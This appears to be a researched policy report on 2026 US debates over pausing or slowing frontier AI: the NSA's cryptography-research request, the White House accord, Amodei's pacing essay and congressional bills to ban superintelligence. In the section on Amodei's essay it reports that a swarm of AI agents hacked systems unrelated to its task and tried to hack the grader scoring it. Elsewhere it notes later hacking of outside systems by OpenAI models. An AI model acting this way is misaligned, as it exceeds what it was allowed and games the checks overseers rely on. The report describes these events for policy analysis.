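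A voluntary review does not give developers a decision they can rely on, and an export directive can arrive without published criteria or a detailed explanation. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Senate bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating later that summer would have come close to what Anthropic wanted, since it let companies challenge a blocked release in court.

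Review may also have been less voluntary than officially stated. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what legal power the government used, so it is unclear whether officials ordered or persuaded companies to hold them back.

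### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets with mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. By the summer of 2026, AI models were making some of those problems look easier. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected, according to VandeHei. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

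The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to New York Times sources cited in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper first reported the request on Thursday, December 3, weeks after it was made.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters in a later report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, however, wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

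The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions, according to Geo News. It might require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and insist on seeing any significant code-breaking results first. The agency had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

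Anthropic and OpenAI did not confirm the pause. In a joint statement on December 5, they acknowledged that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods.

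The statement does not mention a pause, but one of its promises comes close. The companies were adding safeguards to their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, "to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography." If a company can't use its own models to look for new attacks, it has stopped at least part of that research. Yet the companies also defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

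OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's role more openly on a podcast broadcast the next day. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He described encryption as a special case, so his remarks do not suggest he would let the government decide whether OpenAI trains its next model.

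### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who received the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries that threaten systems already in use, because experts need time to assess the discoveries and repair the systems. But Goldwasser argues that governments and companies should not slow the research itself.

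Goldwasser's first reason is that people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, weak methods stay in use for longer. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a halt by legitimate researchers would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

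Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, made the second point more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the anonymous sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in code-breaking is similar, Anthropic has lost about two thirds of its lead in that field.

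These arguments are strong if China is likely to make the discoveries on its own. But VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared China could steal the American companies' work and use it to break encryption. In that case, more American research could help China, at least until the companies can protect their results.

A pause could also give time to replace the vulnerable encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA called on December 2 for the move to post-quantum methods to be sped up immediately, and eight large technology companies backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Pausing until then would make sense only if rivals were unlikely to find the weaknesses sooner, and neither the government nor the companies have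 published evidence on that.

The administration's public position was less clear than its private request. On X, the White House promoted the companies' joint statement, although the statement repeats Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described the episode as cooperation and reminded the companies of the voluntary accord they had signed with Trump in September. Like the companies, he did not mention a pause in the remarks Caputo and colleagues quoted.

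### How the two interventions compare

| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Access to two models already on the market | Research on breaking encryption, according to anonymous sources |
| Who was affected | Foreign nationals by law; all customers in practice | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Legal force | Binding export-control directive | Request, with stricter rules under consideration |
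| Duration | 18 days, June 12 to 30 | Since October at Anthropic and November at Google; no announced end by early December |
| Reason | National security, with no details in the letter; Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak | None given publicly for a pause; reported fears that AI could break encryption and that China could steal the work |

The cryptography request is closer to a pause in AI development than the June directive, because it reportedly stopped companies from doing research, while the directive stopped people from using finished products. The request also had less legal force. The companies may have complied because they shared the NSA's concern, or because the June directive had shown what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

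The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using their own company's models. Some foreign cryptographers similarly feared that, under the NSA's proposals, the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it.

### What this means for a halt to training

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations had opposed a general pause, arguing that China would keep going. The NSA nevertheless asked American companies to stop working on code-breaking, which China could also continue. So the Trump administration does not treat Chinese competition as a reason to reject every unilateral halt. It was willing to accept the disadvantage when the danger was specific, the work was a small part of what the companies do, and a rival might steal the results.

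Supporters of a training pause could make a similar argument about the models themselves, since a rival might steal their weights. But halting frontier training would harm the companies and the country far more than halting code-breaking research. It would delay the companies' main products, and they would have much more reason to refuse a request with no legal force.

The June directive would also be a poor tool for stopping a training run. It controlled who could use two models, and Anthropic could have continued training their successors with American staff. A similar directive covering an unfinished model might still cause serious delays, because AI companies employ many foreign experts. There is no public evidence that the government has issued one.

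The secrecy of the cryptography pause would also be a problem in any deal with China. Months after the private talks began, American reporters were still relying on anonymous sources and disagreed about whether every company had stopped. China would want much better evidence before halting its own work in return.

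## The AI companies' call to slow down and the president's refusal, September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft supported him to varying degrees. President Trump repeatedly rejected the idea over the next two and a half weeks. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for audits but sets no limit on how fast or how far the companies may develop AI.

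### Warnings from inside the companies

The leading developers had been moving towards regulation since the summer. In July, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each published a plan for it. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role, according to Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026).

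By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

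Two Anthropic researchers also warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Some members of Congress responded by calling for new rules. Trump dismissed the fear of extinction on September 10 as he left Dallas, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

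### What Amodei predicted and asked for

In "We Must Pace the Frontier," published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" evaluating its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought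 this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei gave no probability for this outcome. He extrapolated it from one serious incident and several milder ones, including some at Anthropic. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so in early December 2026 it was too early to know whether he was right.

His plan had three steps:

- **Companies** would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
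- **Democracies** would help their AI companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress."
- **Democratic and authoritarian governments** would try to coordinate as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Under the plan, training would continue without a pause. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability, and he thought companies could do this without giving up the American lead.

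Amodei was vaguest about China. In an earlier essay, he had argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and that there was no obvious way to persuade them to stop. In November, he described the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Biden administration had taken much the same approach in 2024.

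### Which executives agreed

Altman agreed on the day the essay was published and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to Stanciuc. Hassabis also supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Garekar and Stanciuc report a specific promise only from Altman. None of the four called for an industry-wide halt to training. An executive could agree that safety work needed time to catch up without accepting a legal limit on the pace of development.

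On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). This was the closest any of these executives came to describing a pause, but OpenAI would decide when any such pause began and ended.

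Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei, playing down the danger of runaway AI and stressing that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang praised the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower but thought the panic had created a false choice, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train frontier models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

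Amodei disagreed with Huang and Zuckerberg over who should be responsible for the pace of AI development. He thought companies needed common limits, while they thought each company could manage its own risks.

### Trump's replies

Trump responded on September 13 while attending the Irish Open at Doonbeg, his golf resort in Ireland (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

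The next day, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Trump called the alarm over AI "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. He also suggested that efforts to slow AI were politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times.

Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president." He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that could bankrupt them.

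The president made his firmest statement in Washington on September 29, at the launch of America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people use government services. He promised to "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and added, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." Rugaber and colleagues took this as a promise that the government would not limit AI development.

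These remarks have no legal force, but they fit the policy Trump had followed since January 2025. They also combine the objections Vance and Kratsios raised separately in 2025. A verified halt in both countries might address Trump's concern about the American lead, but it would not address his belief that the danger is a hoax.

His administration had treated the danger as real in June, when it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. Trump was more willing to accept that a particular model could be dangerous than that the whole industry was moving too fast.

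### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, replied to Amodei on X on September 13. He said the proposal looked like "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. He argued that Anthropic had pulled ahead and now wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also thought the company wanted protection from lawsuits, since it would face "massive product-liability exposure" if its models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

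Anthropic had a lead to protect. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had also written that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, which suggests that the leader might stay ahead.

Several of Anthropic's rivals supported the call, which is the best reply to the claim that a slowdown would simply preserve Anthropic's lead. If that were its only effect, Altman and Musk would probably have opposed it. A limit on the rate of progress, like a pause, would also bind the most advanced company first. However, these supporters all ran very large companies already, and they might all benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

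Amodei's plan required permanent outside evaluators only at frontier companies. This weakens the objection, but a start-up that reached the frontier would eventually have to comply.

Sacks thought regulation would benefit the companies asking for it, while Trump thought strong regulation would bankrupt them. Both could be right only if they had different rules in mind. Sacks's point about liability is also a problem for Trump, because Anthropic would have little to fear from such lawsuits if its models could not do serious harm.

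A selfish motive would not make the danger less real, but it would be a reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei's power but, contrary to Sacks, argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Karpf thinks a race between a few unregulated companies for customers and investment is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes."

### Whether a worried company can slow down alone

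Responding to Amodei's request for government help, Sacks said that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported its decision to slow down, but he told the company to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

He was right about the law for a single company, since no federal rule requires a developer to train its next model or release the one it has. Anthropic adopted the first step of Amodei's plan without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI held back a model two weeks after Sacks's post.

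A company that stops alone removes only the risk from its own models, and its customers and researchers can move to competitors that keep going. Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

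The February decision supports Amodei's view that competition makes it hard for one company to hold back. It also damages his credibility, because he was asking rivals to accept limits seven months after his own company dropped a promise to limit itself. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than a finding that one model's capabilities have outpaced its safeguards.

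Sacks's argument also fails for a joint slowdown, which may require government permission. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a promise by several AI companies to delay better models could look like one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Stanciuc, Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sacks's advice to act alone did not address that request.

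Leaving the decision to each company also assumes that its executives will listen to their own experts. On the day Altman spoke to CNBC, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (described in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The economic cost

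Trump objected on economic grounds that slowing AI would hold back an enormously valuable technology and could ruin the companies building it. Basu cites reports that Anthropic had told prospective investors how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies that depend on raising so much money could struggle if investors expected the government to delay their next products.

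Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing medical progress by a year would lead to many preventable deaths, which makes delay look even more harmful.

The botnet risk he warned about may not outweigh that cost. For example, a 10% chance of $300 billion in damage is an expected loss of $30 billion, and a long industry-wide slowdown could easily cost more. The case for slowing down depends more on Amodei's expectation that the possible damage would keep growing as models became more powerful.

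Pacing would delay the benefits less than a pause would, however, because training would continue, and Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast". A serious accident might delay them longer than a planned slowdown would, by destroying public trust or provoking a much stricter law.

Trump did not publish an estimate of what a slowdown would cost, and Amodei's essay does not fully compare the costs and benefits. The economic objection is strong against a long halt to all AI work but much weaker against a delay of a few months between frontier models.

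### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump had lunch with the technology executives at the White House on September 29, hours after promising never to stifle AI. He told reporters afterwards that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation automatically.

He and the companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The other signatories were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six companies that signed.

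Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Unlike a constitution, the accord creates no powers, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Provision | What the companies promised | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and resolving problems promptly | No |
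| First layer: internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | It could reveal a reason to stop, but does not require the company to do so |
| Second layer: internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Only if the company decides that a fix requires it |
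| Third layer: outside auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work | No, the auditor can only report its findings |
| Fourth layer: independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Yes, if the board uses its own authority over the company |
| Regular meetings | Update safety standards and best practices as models improve | Only if the companies later agree on a limit |
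| Possible legislation | Acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law | Only if Congress passes a law that allows it |

The accord sets no penalties, no limit on computing power or capability, and no test result that would require a company to stop training. It also gives the government no power to order a halt. A board committee could halt a training run if an auditor found a serious problem, but it could have done that before the accord.

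The first layer goes further than the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023, which required testing before release. Companies must now also monitor models during training, which could help them discover a dangerous model before they finish it. The 2026 accord also requires an outside check on whether companies' controls work, but not on whether the models are safe enough to build.

The opening statement is close to the position of Huang and Zuckerberg, since it makes each company responsible for its own technology. The accord includes part of Amodei's first step, outside auditors or evaluators, but does not promise them the ongoing, employee-like access he wanted. It also sets no limits on the rate of progress and has no plan for coordinating with China. The regular meetings could become a place to negotiate common limits, but the accord does not give the companies an antitrust waiver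 to do so.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", but they probably wanted different next steps. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg describes it as something "the whole industry could come to", meant to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Basu reports that Sacks treated the work as finished, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

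Outside observers saw the accord as a choice to let the industry regulate itself. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework. Londono (2026) called that framework "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation.

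### The order to rename AI

Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He asked Congress to write the new name into law. The order did not change the legal definition of artificial intelligence, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

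Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and some proposals would ban only that. The administration's term "Super Intelligence" now also covers simple chatbots, so a ban on superintelligence could sound like a ban on all AI. A federal official who praises "Super Intelligence" may not be endorsing AI that surpasses humans.

### The deadlines for the accord

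By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wanted Congress to go further than the accord and proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and would govern the pace of frontier development more generally. The assessment, auditing and evaluator requirements overlap with the accord, but the speed limits would restrict development itself.

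The White House instead set deadlines for carrying out the existing promises. On December 3, it announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord itself set no timetable, so the deadlines make it easier to tell whether the companies are keeping their word. A company that has not hired an auditor by January, for example, will have missed a deadline. The accord is still not law, and the companies remain free to train new models in the meantime.

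The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may start work without knowing the minimum a company's controls must meet. If everyone is on time, the standards will be ready about six weeks before the period in which Amodei feared a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

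## Bills in Congress to pause or ban advanced AI, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and September 2026, members of Congress introduced bills to require AI testing, halt data centre construction and ban superintelligence. None had become law by early December 2026. The strictest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development in the United States even if other countries did not. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improved the prospects for AI legislation, but a bill that President Trump opposed would still need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

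### Compulsory testing

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a milder bill than their 2023 proposal to license AI developers. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, if the energy secretary asked, hand over code, training data and model weights.

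A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could keep training a model and use it internally to build the next one.

The bill also doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet before release. Government testers would look for dangers such as a model deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown, and would give the developer a formal report. A developer that had cooperated could then release the model even if the report found serious dangers.

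Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leaves stronger limits for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not address negotiations with other countries.

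A year later the bill had not reached a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which the two senators told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited the recent hacking by swarms of AI agents. Hawley described the bill in modest terms, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

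### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, as his House partner. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the halt, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

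The draft published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quotes the March 2023 pause letter at length. It also quotes a later statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

The proposal was closer to a cap than to the pause that the letter asked for. It would have frozen most of the country's AI computing power at its existing level, but companies could have gone on training models of any size in the data centres they already had. Developers could not have kept enlarging their biggest training runs for long without new buildings, though better algorithms would still have improved their models.

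The construction freeze would also have limited more than frontier training, because hospitals and businesses use data centres to run existing models. Developers could have tried to build abroad instead. To discourage this, Sanders included controls on exporting advanced chips to countries without laws to protect people from the dangers of AI.

The ending condition would have given the industry a strong reason to accept some regulation. Normally, senators who dislike a proposed AI law can block it and leave companies free to build, but under the moratorium, blocking the law would have kept construction frozen.

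Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) used the proposal as an example of disagreements among Democrats, citing comments by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain warning signs, and impose a temporary pause on large models.

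*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) says the bill defines superintelligence in two ways: AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and AI that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an undated summary by Sanders and Casar, gives a broader version of the first definition, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance. That version would also have banned AI that is only as good as people, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence.

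Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. An AI system might beat the average adult at most mental tasks years before it beat the best expert in each field, so a court's ruling on a model could depend on which comparison it chose. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a narrower definition, under which a system must also be able to work independently for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. But their bill would only have the government study superintelligence.

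The second ban would apply earlier. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Deployment includes use inside the company, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves alone. The bill lists six such traits. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these among them:

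- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. This is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days, compared with 29 days for Biden's threshold. Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this one would also stop companies from training models as powerful as GPT-4.

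Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so the bill sets no fixed length. Federal agencies often take a year or more to write a major rule, and the new department would first have to hire its staff. A president who opposed the pause would have a reason to set up the department quickly, but supporters in Congress could prolong the pause by withholding money for staff.

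After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. This licensing system would be stricter than what the Senate considered in 2023 and 2024, because the government could stop a company both before training and before release.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. Reason points out that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is usually reckless if they knowingly ignore a serious risk, so an executive who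 did so could be punished even if they had hoped the model would be harmless.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Some safety advocates had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was needed.

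### Whether the bill would outlaw existing AI

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would make today's AI illegal because of what a future system might do. Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which Sanders and Casar wrote that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." The bill lists both abilities as banned traits.

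The evidence on AI research is slightly less clear than the press release suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, AI alone had raised the rate of progress by between 50% and 100%. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the clause also covers a model that automates research, even if the acceleration is small, because, as Schlangen notes, that half of the clause has no such qualifier.

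Hacking is a clearer case, because the swarm of AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 had plainly shown the ability the bill describes. The deception trait might cover even more models, since an ordinary chatbot can mislead someone if a user asks it to play a liar. Because the bill also forbids possession, a hobbyist who has downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits might be breaking the law.

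The criticism is largely correct about what the bill says, but this may not be a drafting mistake. Sanders and Casar cited what current models could do as a reason to pass the bill, so they presumably wanted it to cover those models. Casar had answered a broader version of the objection in September, telling Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". A specialised drug-discovery model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and lacking the listed traits could presumably continue.

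The sponsors' summary also suggests a way for companies to keep some existing models. The new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removal might work for some weapons knowledge, but it would be much harder for the ability to do AI research, because a model that writes good software can also write the software used to train other models.

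The pause would end once the department had its rules in place, but the ban on precursor traits would continue. A frontier developer could therefore wait out the pause and still be unable to resume work on its best model, so the ban would act as a cap on capability. A narrower bill could set a measurable threshold for each trait, such as a score on a specified hacking test, so that companies would know in advance which models were legal.

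### A pause that would not wait for China

The bill's pause and ban would apply regardless of what other countries do. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and to work with allies and use export controls to stop anyone from developing it. The new department would pursue the agreements with the State Department, but the pause would begin before that department existed and could end without any agreement.

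Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set limits based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry." His reply is a good argument for regulation, but it is not an answer to the question of what happens if China continues.

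Sanders has a stronger answer for superintelligence. In a statement quoted by Stan, he compared AI companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff, who need to do more than slow down: "You hit the brakes." If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and it makes sense to stop even if a rival doesn't. The argument is weaker for the pause, because models trained with 10^25 operations have obvious economic and military uses and people can mostly control them. China could gain a real advantage by developing them while American companies waited.

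Sanders also urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits to AI. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wanted an agreement "on basic inspections and safety standards". Khanna's proposal is more modest than a pause, but a reciprocal pause would also need inspections.

### Bills that one senator could stop

Other members wanted the government to be able to review AI models or shut them down, without a general halt to AI development. According to Roll Call, a House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. A weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would produce only voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

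Two senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried first with his AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked in mid-September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, followed on September 29 with a mandatory-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner's office said Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 election.

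Cruz probably objected partly because he was still negotiating a safety bill with Thune and Klobuchar. Everett and Gold quoted him that day as "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. Passing Warner's bill separately would have given Democrats a safety law without the preemption of state laws that Cruz wanted in return.

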